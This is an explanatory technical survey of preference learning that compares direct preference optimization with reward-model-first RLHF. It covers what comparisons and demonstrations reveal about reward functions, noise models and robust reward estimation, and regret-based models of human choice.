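Fitting a reward first should make no difference if the algebra is exact. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealized conditions, both routes lead to the same policy with any amount of data. The main condition is that the reward functions the reward network can represent (its reward class) are exactly the implicit rewards of the policies the policy network can represent (its policy class). Training must also find the exact optimum. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it, so the extra stage can lose information but not add any.

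Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the classes are too small. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
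| Policy class contains the best policy | both routes are optimal | direct route is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Policy class does not contain it | two-stage route is at least as good, sometimes better | either can win, but they tie if the classes match |

In the top right cell, the two-stage route optimizes a wrong reward, while the direct route can still find the best policy. In the bottom left cell, the two-stage route learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. The direct route instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, which can be a different policy.

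*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which the direct route lowers the average reward. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and produces the answers in the proportions exp(θ) : exp(−θ) : 1, so making the first more likely makes the second less likely. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, whose rewards differ by 1, the direct route with β = 1 sets θ close to 1. The probability of the second answer, which is the best, then falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Given enough comparisons, the two-stage route would learn all three rewards from the same data and move θ in the opposite direction.

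The problem in this example can occur even if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and more data would not fix it. The policy can't fit every comparison at once, so it fits the pairs that occur most often. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding extra variables to the loss so that the policy doesn't have to account for the whole reward alone. In their tests on language models, this matched people's preferences on new data better than the standard loss did.

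Collecting new comparisons during training may also help. Shi and colleagues find that it can beat both routes when the two classes match and neither is large enough. But it may not help at all when only the policy class is too small, even with a sampling rule designed for the purpose.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using another network as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route did better with a good reward model and a weak policy, and the direct route did better with a weak reward model and a good policy. The two-stage route also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was too poor. However, the good reward model was simply the true reward, which favoured the two-stage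 route. The results may also explain why direct preference optimization did so well in its original experiments, because Shi and colleagues consider the reward model in one of them relatively weak.

### Is judging simpler than acting?

In practice the two-stage route often performs better, even when the policy and reward model have nearly the same design. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarizing online posts. They started the policy and the reward model from the same language model and trained both on the same comparisons. For the second stage, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a new comparison. Both routes used the loss from direct preference optimization, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm could not explain any difference. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage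 points higher. A reward model could also improve a policy already trained with direct preference optimization, without any new human data.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out simpler explanations:

- Extra training was not the cause, because both routes took the same number of steps.
- If the additional pairs merely made the search easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely raised the win rate.
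- If reward models were only better at using varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the summaries came from one policy, and it did not.
- Reward models did predict preferences more accurately than implicit rewards, but this was already true on data like the training data, so it needed an explanation itself.

Their own explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a few comparisons may be enough to learn that reaching the goal without crossing a wall is best, whereas a policy must specify which way to turn at every junction. The reward model is therefore easier to learn from limited data, and the second stage can be limited to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This is the traditional argument for inverse reinforcement learning over behavioural cloning, applied to comparisons.

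Although each policy has an implicit reward, that reward isn't as simple as an explicit one, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the first token has to reflect how well the rest of the answer is likely to go. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that in this setting each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and the policy has to represent that Q-function. Going from a Q-function to a policy is easy, but going from a reward to a Q-function requires solving the whole planning problem. The reward and the Q-function contain the same information, but the Q-function is much harder to write down, just as the best move in every chess position is much harder to write down than the rules that determine it.

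If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as acting. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to plan, the reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In the other case, the true reward was the overlap with a human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The reward model brought no improvement here.

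Both results fit the explanation, but the second is weaker evidence than it seems. A reward model that has never seen the human summary of a post can't reliably score overlap with it, and a poor reward model would help little under almost any explanation. The theory also predicts that the gap will close with unlimited data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers added data. They attribute this to the dataset still being far too small.

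Shi and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a simple reward does help. Each answer has two tokens, and the reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, plus a known contribution from the second token. Training the reward model can take advantage of most features being irrelevant, so its error shrinks like k log(d)/n with n comparisons. The policy must also account for the second token's value, which makes all d features matter, so its error shrinks only like d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the errors are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

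However, achieving the smaller error requires a search over sets of features that is generally impractical. A practical method has a weaker guarantee, the square root of k log(d)/n. The proof that the direct route can do no better than d/n applies when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, the practical method's guarantee is about 0.008, worse than the direct route's 0.001. The theorem therefore proves that a gap exists in principle, but not that ordinary training would produce it. In the GPT-2 experiments, reward models did predict preferences better than implicit rewards when there were few comparisons.

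### Objections and mixed methods

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one version of the argument, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the network has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a language model on pairs of routes through a graph, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new comparisons, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the same network never produced a correct route.

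This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on how much training has changed an answer's probability. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion and leaves the wrong answer's unchanged, the difference in implicit reward at β = 1 is log 10, or 2.3. The predicted preference for the correct answer is then 91%, even though the model will almost never write it. In this experiment, direct preference optimization almost completely solved preference-based inverse reinforcement learning but completely failed at preference-based apprenticeship learning, so although a single network can contain solutions to both problems, solving one doesn't guarantee solving the other.

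Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Raising the probability of one answer may not raise the probability of a paraphrase with different tokens, and can even lower it, whereas a separate reward model scores an internal representation that is often similar for both answers. In their tests on six language models, separate reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of reward model, the implicit rewards did as well or better. This explanation does not refute Swamy and colleagues, because their argument is about how much data each network needs, not whether it can produce good answers. But it gives another reason for the lower accuracy they observed, so it is less clear why separate reward models did better in these experiments than that they did.

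The difference between judging and acting may also change during training. In controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that language models are reliably better at verifying a fact than at producing it only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites other types of tasks where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

According to the overview in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), direct preference optimization is simpler and often strong, but carefully tuned reinforcement learning can beat it on harder preference data, especially when exploring new answers helps. *DDO-RM* (2026) uses the results of Shi and colleagues as a reason to fit a reward first, but warns that those results depend on particular reward and policy classes and do not show that fitting a reward first is always better.

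The routes can also be combined. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that fits a separate preference model to existing comparisons, then trains the policy on the best and worst of its own answers, much as in the summarization experiment. This keeps the simple loss and lets the policy learn from its own new answers, but it again requires the separate model that direct preference optimization was meant to remove.

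## How much comparisons reveal about the reward, compared with demonstrations

Different reward functions may predict the same answers to comparisons, however a program uses those comparisons to learn a policy. More comparisons reduce random error, but even unlimited data cannot distinguish between such functions. The feasible set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the data. If it contains more than one function even with unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable. Demonstrations have the same problem, so we need to know which kind of data leaves the smaller feasible set and whether the remaining ambiguity does any harm.

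### When ambiguity is harmless

For example, a thermostat with discount factor γ = 0.9 could have either of two reward functions. The comfort reward gives 1 for every step that begins in a warm room. The lump-sum reward gives 9 for warming a cold room and −9 for letting a warm room go cold.

| Step | Comfort reward | Lump-sum reward |
|---|---|---|
| cold room stays cold | 0 | 0 |
| cold room becomes warm | 0 | 9 |
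| warm room stays warm | 1 | 0 |
| warm room becomes cold | 1 | −9 |

Suppose the room starts cold, warms up in the first step and then stays warm. The comfort return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the lump-sum return is 9 + 0 + 0 + … = 9. If the room goes cold again in the second step and stays cold, both returns are 0.9. The returns are equal for every trajectory that starts in a cold room and differ by 10 for every trajectory that starts in a warm one. Since the thermostat doesn't control the room's starting temperature, both rewards favour the same policies.

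This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. In the example, the potential is 10 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation of why this is harmless. Each potential enters the return when the program arrives in a state and cancels when the program leaves it. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left over, and the first of these terms shrinks to nothing as the trajectory goes on. All trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best however the environment responds to actions.

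Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a general test. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. The answer depends on the intended use. The comfort and lump-sum rewards are interchangeable for controlling the heater, but not for deciding how much an hour of warmth is worth to the owner.

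### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and colleagues applied this test to several kinds of demonstrations and comparisons. They assume that the rules of the environment are known and that the data follow the assumed model exactly. In every row, the data cannot determine the rewards for steps that can never happen.

| Data | What stays open | Always enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
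|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | everything except which actions are best in the states visited | yes |
| Noisily optimal demonstrations | potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | nothing | yes |
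| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least the scale, and in some environments much more | no |

**Optimal demonstrations.** The theorem assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions, so any action the demonstrator never takes must be worse. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it doesn't reveal how much worse the other actions are. A reward function fits the demonstrations if we can give each state a value Ψ(s) such that

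the average of R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the demonstrator's actions. Under the comfort reward, leaving the heater off for one step in a cold room loses 0.9 in return. The demonstrator would behave identically if it lost 900. Recorded demonstrations also leave the reward almost free in states that the demonstrator never enters, such as the moments after a crash that a good driver avoids.

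**Noisily optimal demonstrations.** In one standard model, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Under the comfort reward, Q is 9 for switching the heater on in a cold room and 8.1 for leaving it off. With β = 1, the demonstrator switches it on 71% of the time. A program can reverse the calculation, because the log-odds of 71% are 0.9, the difference between the two Q values. A demonstrator who makes such mistakes therefore reveals more about the reward than one who makes none.

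Demonstrations still can't rule out potential shaping, because it lowers Q by the same amount for every action in a state, and the demonstrator's choice depends only on differences in Q. The program also can't determine how an action's reward depends on which state follows. Suppose an action leads to each of two states half the time. The rewards for the two outcomes could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 101 and −99. The average is 1 in each case, and the demonstrator has to act before knowing the outcome. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves this average S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. A person who compares finished trajectories sees which outcome occurred, so comparisons can distinguish these rewards. With unlimited data, this is probably the most important advantage of comparisons over demonstrations.

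**Noisy comparisons.** Here the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. If people can compare fragments of any length, they can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If they prefer the step with probability P, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(P / (1 − P))

A step preferred to the empty fragment 73% of the time has a reward of 1 when β = 1. Comparing every possible step this way recovers the whole reward function, including the difference between the comfort and lump-sum rewards. But it's hard to say what preferring a step to nothing would mean in practice. Christiano and colleagues' raters compared clips of roughly equal length, and such comparisons don't reveal a constant added to every step. The constant is harmless if the task never ends, because adding it is then a form of potential shaping, but if the task can end, a constant that is too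 high rewards a robot for never finishing.

Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal a little less. They cannot distinguish the comfort reward from the lump-sum reward if the room always starts cold. If it sometimes starts warm, people can compare a warm start with a cold one, and the two rewards predict different preferences. This is why the potential must be the same in every starting state for the rewards to be indistinguishable. These comparisons are almost as informative as the exact return of every trajectory, because they leave only a constant shared by all the returns undetermined.

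Demonstrations are at less of a disadvantage when a task consists of a single action. Comparisons then determine the reward up to a constant in each state, as they do for each prompt to a language model. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), knowing the reward of one reference action fixes that constant. Demonstrations from a noisily optimal demonstrator who chooses among the same actions also determine the reward up to a constant in each state, provided that the program has the full list of options. For longer tasks, many rewards can explain a noisy demonstrator, including the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which is much like the implicit reward in direct preference optimization. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalization to pick out one of these rewards.

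### Why noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones

Noiseless comparisons can be too ambiguous to determine the best policy when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a task can end in one of three ways, worth 0, 1 and x, where x is more than 1. Someone who never makes a mistake always prefers x to 1 and 1 to 0, so their answers are the same for x = 1.5 and x = 10, however often we ask. But a program may have to choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of x or 0. It should take the sure 1 if x is 1.5, because the gamble is then worth 0.75 on average, and the gamble if x is 10, because it is then worth 5.

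Someone who makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model (with β = 1) provides the missing information. They choose an option worth x over one worth 1 about 62% of the time if x is 1.5, and 99.99% of the time if x is 10. The log-odds of this choice equal x − 1, so the choice frequency determines x. The mistakes are informative because they become rarer as the difference in value grows.

This takes a lot of data when the difference is large. With x = 10, people choose the worse outcome only about once in 8,100 comparisons. Estimating x with a standard error of half a unit would require about 32,000 comparisons between x and 1. If there were also outcomes worth 4 and 7, about 800 comparisons between neighbouring outcomes would be enough. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so its conclusion is the same in both cases.

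Noiseless comparisons can also measure x if people can compare sequences of outcomes. With γ = 0.9, getting 1 twice in a row is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is more than 1.5 but less than 10, so comparing it with getting x once shows whether x is 1.5 or 10. How much such comparisons reveal depends on the environment, which is why Skalse and colleagues can give only bounds for noiseless comparisons of fragments. In some environments, ties between sequences determine every ratio between rewards, leaving only the scale unknown. In others, such as one where a single rewarded step leads to a state with no further reward, any positive reward for that step fits the comparisons.

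*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers the case where people can rank all conceivable trajectories without error. If γ is at least 0.5, this ranking determines the returns up to scale and an added constant. But many of these trajectories may be impossible in the actual environment. If people rank only the possible ones and the environment is a tree, in which no state recurs, the values can again be stretched without changing the order.

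We could also ask people to compare gambles. If someone is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a 10% chance of x (with 0 otherwise), x must be 10. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between such lotteries over trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, shaping by a potential that is equal in all starting states, and the rewards of steps that never occur. This method doesn't rely on people making mistakes, but it requires them to weigh probabilities consistently.

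### When the noise has a different form

Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. An error only in the scale of the noise has little effect. If the program assumes β = 1 but people are twice as reliable, it infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But the scale matters in RLHF, because doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

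An error in the shape is worse. Suppose x is 10 and people press a random button 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. They then choose 1 over 0 about 71% of the time and x over 1 about 95% of the time. A program that fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to these two frequencies infers values of 0.89 and 3.83 instead of 1 and 10. It would then choose a sure 1 over a one-in-five chance of x, because it estimates the sure 1 at 0.89 and the gamble at 0.77, although the gamble is really worth 2. More data would only narrow the estimates around the wrong values.

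The noise may also vary from one pair to another. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ

where v is the reward, βᵢⱼ is the attention people give to the pair, and ηᵢⱼ is a default tendency to pick one of the options regardless of reward. If the defaults can be anything, every reward function fits the data. Even if all the defaults are zero, only the order of the rewards is certain. A 62% preference for x over 1 could mean that x is 1.5 and people paid full attention, or that x is 10 and they paid one eighteenth as much. A larger network or a Bayesian prior can't settle this from the choices alone.

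Asking other questions alongside comparisons can reveal more about the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) allows each answer from a language model to have its own average reward and its own spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The paper proposes also asking how often an answer clears each of two fixed standards. If an answer clears a standard of 0 in 84% of cases and a standard of 1 in 50%, its average reward must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.

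Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that noise reliably indicates how strong a preference is, and they analyze training without that information. They model a language model as a set of m strategies learned in pretraining, plus a rule that assigns queries to strategies. The rule can't distinguish every query, so it has to use a single strategy for some mixed groups of queries. As with chance in the earlier example, the best strategy for a group depends on how much each query gains or loses. They prove that for any training method, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model outperforms the one the method produces by a factor of at least about √m.

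Comparisons that record only which answer is preferred can undervalue a strategy that checks its own work. Such a strategy may lose slightly to a direct answer on most easy questions but gain a great deal on a few hard ones. Zhao and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and it usually preferred the one without. Because both answers were correct, these comparisons contain no information about how valuable backtracking is when it prevents a mistake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that no method using only the direction of each preference can always select the model people would like best.

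Noise doesn't always solve this, even when it has a known form. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model without exponentials, in which the probability of choosing A is U(A) / (U(A) + U(B)). Suppose strategy A is worth 0.2 and B 0.1 on one query, while A is worth 0.5 and B 1 on another. People choose A two thirds of the time on the first query and B two thirds of the time on the second. The frequencies would be the same if A and B were worth 1 and 0.5 on the first query and 0.1 and 0.2 on the second, but then A would have the higher total instead of B. Zhao and colleagues propose collecting a few direct ratings as well. If the comparisons are error-free, a number of ratings that grows as the square of log m is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

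Inferring a reward from demonstrations also depends on a model of human error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people discount the future and respond to risk differently from what the standard models assume. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model to smaller ones. When people compare trajectories, the reward is easier to identify if they judge regret than if they judge the sum of rewards, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), which extends this kind of analysis to several objectives.

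### With a limited number of answers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that about p + 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough in principle to learn a reward that is a weighted sum of p known features, if people can state exactly how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another. They expect to need many more in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether the reward has this form or which comparisons to choose.

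Whether ordinary comparisons or demonstrations reveal more about the reward can depend on the amount of data. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the feasible set in a small grid world with two features. After five queries of one type, demonstrations left the smallest set because each one ruled out many alternatives at once, as in the example of the robot carrying a cup. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest set because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points. Larian and colleagues also prove that the set left by all comparisons lies strictly inside the set left by all optimal demonstrations.

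This seems to contradict Skalse and colleagues, who found that optimal demonstrations are always enough to find an optimal policy, while noiseless comparisons sometimes are not. The findings differ because Larian and colleagues treat each demonstration as a set of comparisons between trajectories, which works only when actions have predictable outcomes, as in their experiments. When outcomes are uncertain, a demonstrator who chooses an even chance of x or 0 over a sure 1 reveals that x is at least 2. No number of noiseless comparisons among the three outcomes would reveal this.

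Compared trajectories also have to differ in something that matters to the reward. In a second environment, which contained lava, randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Many comparisons therefore revealed nothing about the most important part of the reward, and letting a person stop the robot just before it entered the lava worked better than comparisons.

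### Moving to a different environment

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can cause harm in another. Suppose an action again leads to each of two states half the time, and its average reward is 1. In a new environment, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The average is still 1 if the rewards are 1 and 1, but it is 1.2 if they are 2 and 0, and 21 if they are 101 and −99. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever average reward we choose for each action whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function in the feasible set will produce it. This applies to anything that can be computed from the Q-function, including both kinds of demonstrations.

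This particular theorem does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories, because they leave no freedom to redistribute reward among the possible next states. They do leave potential shaping undetermined, but that is harmless under any transition probabilities. However, they also leave the reward undetermined for steps that were impossible in the old environment, so they guarantee nothing if the new environment allows such steps.

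The theorem also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. Many methods let them depend only on the current state and action, which rules out redistribution but makes potential shaping more dangerous. In the thermostat example, the lump-sum reward becomes 9 for switching the heater on in a cold room, −9 for switching it off in a warm room, and 0 otherwise. This works as long as the heater always warms the room. If the thermostat is moved to a house where the heater works only half the time in a cold room, the program receives 9 for every attempt, even a failed one. Its best policy is then to switch the heater off whenever the room is warm so that it can earn those rewards again, whereas under the comfort reward it would keep the room warm. Comparing whole trajectories from a cold start in the old house would not have prevented this, since the heater never failed there.

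One solution is to collect data in several environments. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations in one environment can be enough to learn a reward that transfers when the transition probabilities change slightly. For arbitrary changes, demonstrations in two environments are enough if the environments differ sufficiently. Larian and colleagues show that comparisons need varied environments too. If every trajectory in a building has the same number of stairs, even unlimited comparisons of them can't reveal how the owner feels about stairs.

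In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide guarantees for a limited number of demonstrations. Their program chooses the environment in which the expert will demonstrate next. It first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a change in each part of the reward, and picks the environment that would add the most information to the demonstrations already collected. If the behaviour wouldn't respond to a change at all, as with potential shaping, no amount of data from that environment can reveal that change.

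After n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In other environments, some error may remain permanently. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known. An expert who doesn't fit the model adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

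### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, the two together are strictly more informative than either alone. For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and x. An error-free preference for x over 1 shows that x is greater than 1. A demonstrator who takes a sure 1 and never an even chance of x or 0 shows that x is less than 2. Together, they narrow the feasible set to values of x between 1 and 2.

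However, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined within one environment. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories already contain everything that recorded noisy demonstrations could add. The theoretical case for combining the two is therefore strongest when people rarely make mistakes, when the noise model is doubtful, or when the data come from different environments. There are also practical reasons to combine them when data are limited, which experiments have explored.

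### Choosing well despite the ambiguity

Most methods pick one reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that this choice is arbitrary and gives no indication of how wrong the result might be. They start by writing each piece of feedback as a condition on the reward r. Let G be the return of a trajectory, J the expected return of a policy, and J\* the highest expected return that any policy can achieve:

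| Feedback | Reward functions it allows |
|---|---|
| the demonstrator's policy is optimal | J(demonstrator) = J\* |
| the demonstrator's policy is within t of optimal | J(demonstrator) ≥ J\* − t |
| the demonstrator is noisily optimal | the demonstrator's policy is best for the return plus a bonus for randomness |
| trajectory 2 is at least as good as trajectory 1 | G(1) ≤ G(2) |
| people choose trajectory 1 with probability q | exp(G(1)) / (exp(G(1)) + exp(G(2))) = q |
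| policy 2 is at least as good as policy 1 | J(1) ≤ J(2) |

The feasible set contains the reward functions that meet all the conditions at once. Lazzati and Metelli then define a loss L(r, c), which measures how bad it would be to choose c if r were the true reward. Their robust approach selects the c with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimize over c the maximum of L(r, c) over all r in the feasible set

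They call the resulting worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the intended use. It measures how much the ambiguity matters, whereas Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no.

Suppose we know only that x lies between 1 and 10, and want to estimate how much better a gamble with an even chance of x or 0 is than a sure 1. The difference in expected value, x/2 − 1, is between −0.5 and 4. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 1.75, which is wrong by at most 2.25. The same information is more useful if we only have to choose between the two options, because the gamble is at most 0.5 worse than the sure 1 and could be as much as 4 better.

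Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the reward functions that give the largest difference in expected return between the two policies, M, and the smallest, m. It then returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which has a worst-case error of (M − m)/2. When Rob-ReL has to estimate policies and transitions from samples, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

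They illustrated this with a simulated person, Alice, and a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. Alice valued the items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. The program was not given these numbers, only six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Given this feedback, the difference between the two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not show which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL estimated the difference at 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

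*Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out two practical problems with feasible sets. A feasible set contains infinitely many reward functions, so no algorithm can list them, and it excludes a reward function that narrowly misses a condition just as it excludes one that is completely wrong. Rob-ReL avoids the first problem, because it needs only the two extremes, but not the second. Its guarantee holds only if the true reward satisfies every condition. The algorithm can allow for a demonstrator who is somewhat worse than optimal, but it assumes that every comparison is correct. If Alice had pressed the wrong button once, her true reward could have fallen outside the set, and the worst-case error of 0.82 would no longer have been guaranteed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes the corresponding assumption for demonstrations by recovering a feasible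 set from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal.

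## What a person's comparison expresses

In both preference-based inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based apprenticeship learning, what a program infers from comparisons depends on an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people add up the rewards in each trajectory they see and tend to prefer the one with the higher total. If they judge by something else, the program can fit their answers well and still misinterpret them.

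In 2017 Wirth and colleagues pointed out one version of the problem in comparisons of single actions. Someone who prefers switching the heater on to leaving it off may mean that this is better in the long run, or only that its immediate effect is better. If they mean the long run, the program can take the preferred action in every state. If they mean the immediate effect, their preferences aren't enough to choose actions, because the program has no way to weigh a good effect in one state against a bad effect in another. Comparisons of short clips are ambiguous in the same way, since the clips end before all the consequences have appeared.

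### Reward collected or mistakes made

Suppose a robot has to reach its charger and loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. Two clips both start with the robot 6 steps away. In clip A, it takes two steps towards the charger and ends up 4 steps away. In clip B, it takes two steps away from the charger, picks up a coin worth 1 point, and ends up 8 steps away.

The standard model uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. With G for this sum and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),

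P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B))

Clip A has a partial return of −2 and clip B of −1, so the model predicts that only 27% of people prefer A.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

When nothing is random, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − (G + V\*(end))

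where V\*(s) is the highest return the robot could still get from state s. From 6 steps away, V\* is −6. Clip A has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, because the robot made no mistakes. Clip B has a regret of −6 − (−1 − 8) = 3. The regret model therefore predicts that 95% of people prefer A.

The two models disagree because partial return ignores where a clip starts and ends. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the partial return, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash. The models agree when two trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance, so the choice of model matters most for short clips.

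With chance, regret is the sum over the clip's steps of

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

where Q\* is the Q-function for optimal behaviour. Each term measures how much worse the chosen action was than the best one, judged before anyone knew the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so a clip of someone buying the winning ticket has a regret of 0.9 but a partial return of 99. The regret model predicts that 71% of people prefer a clip of someone who didn't buy a ticket. The partial return model predicts that practically nobody does.

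### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught these values to online workers as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

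The average logistic penalty was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the recorded answer. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. In a more direct test that held the difference in partial return constant, people still favoured clips in which the van's prospects improved, which partial return alone can't explain.

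Regret had a larger advantage when the researchers learned reward functions from the answers. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although regret usually still performed slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that part, the model led to driving that was worse than random.

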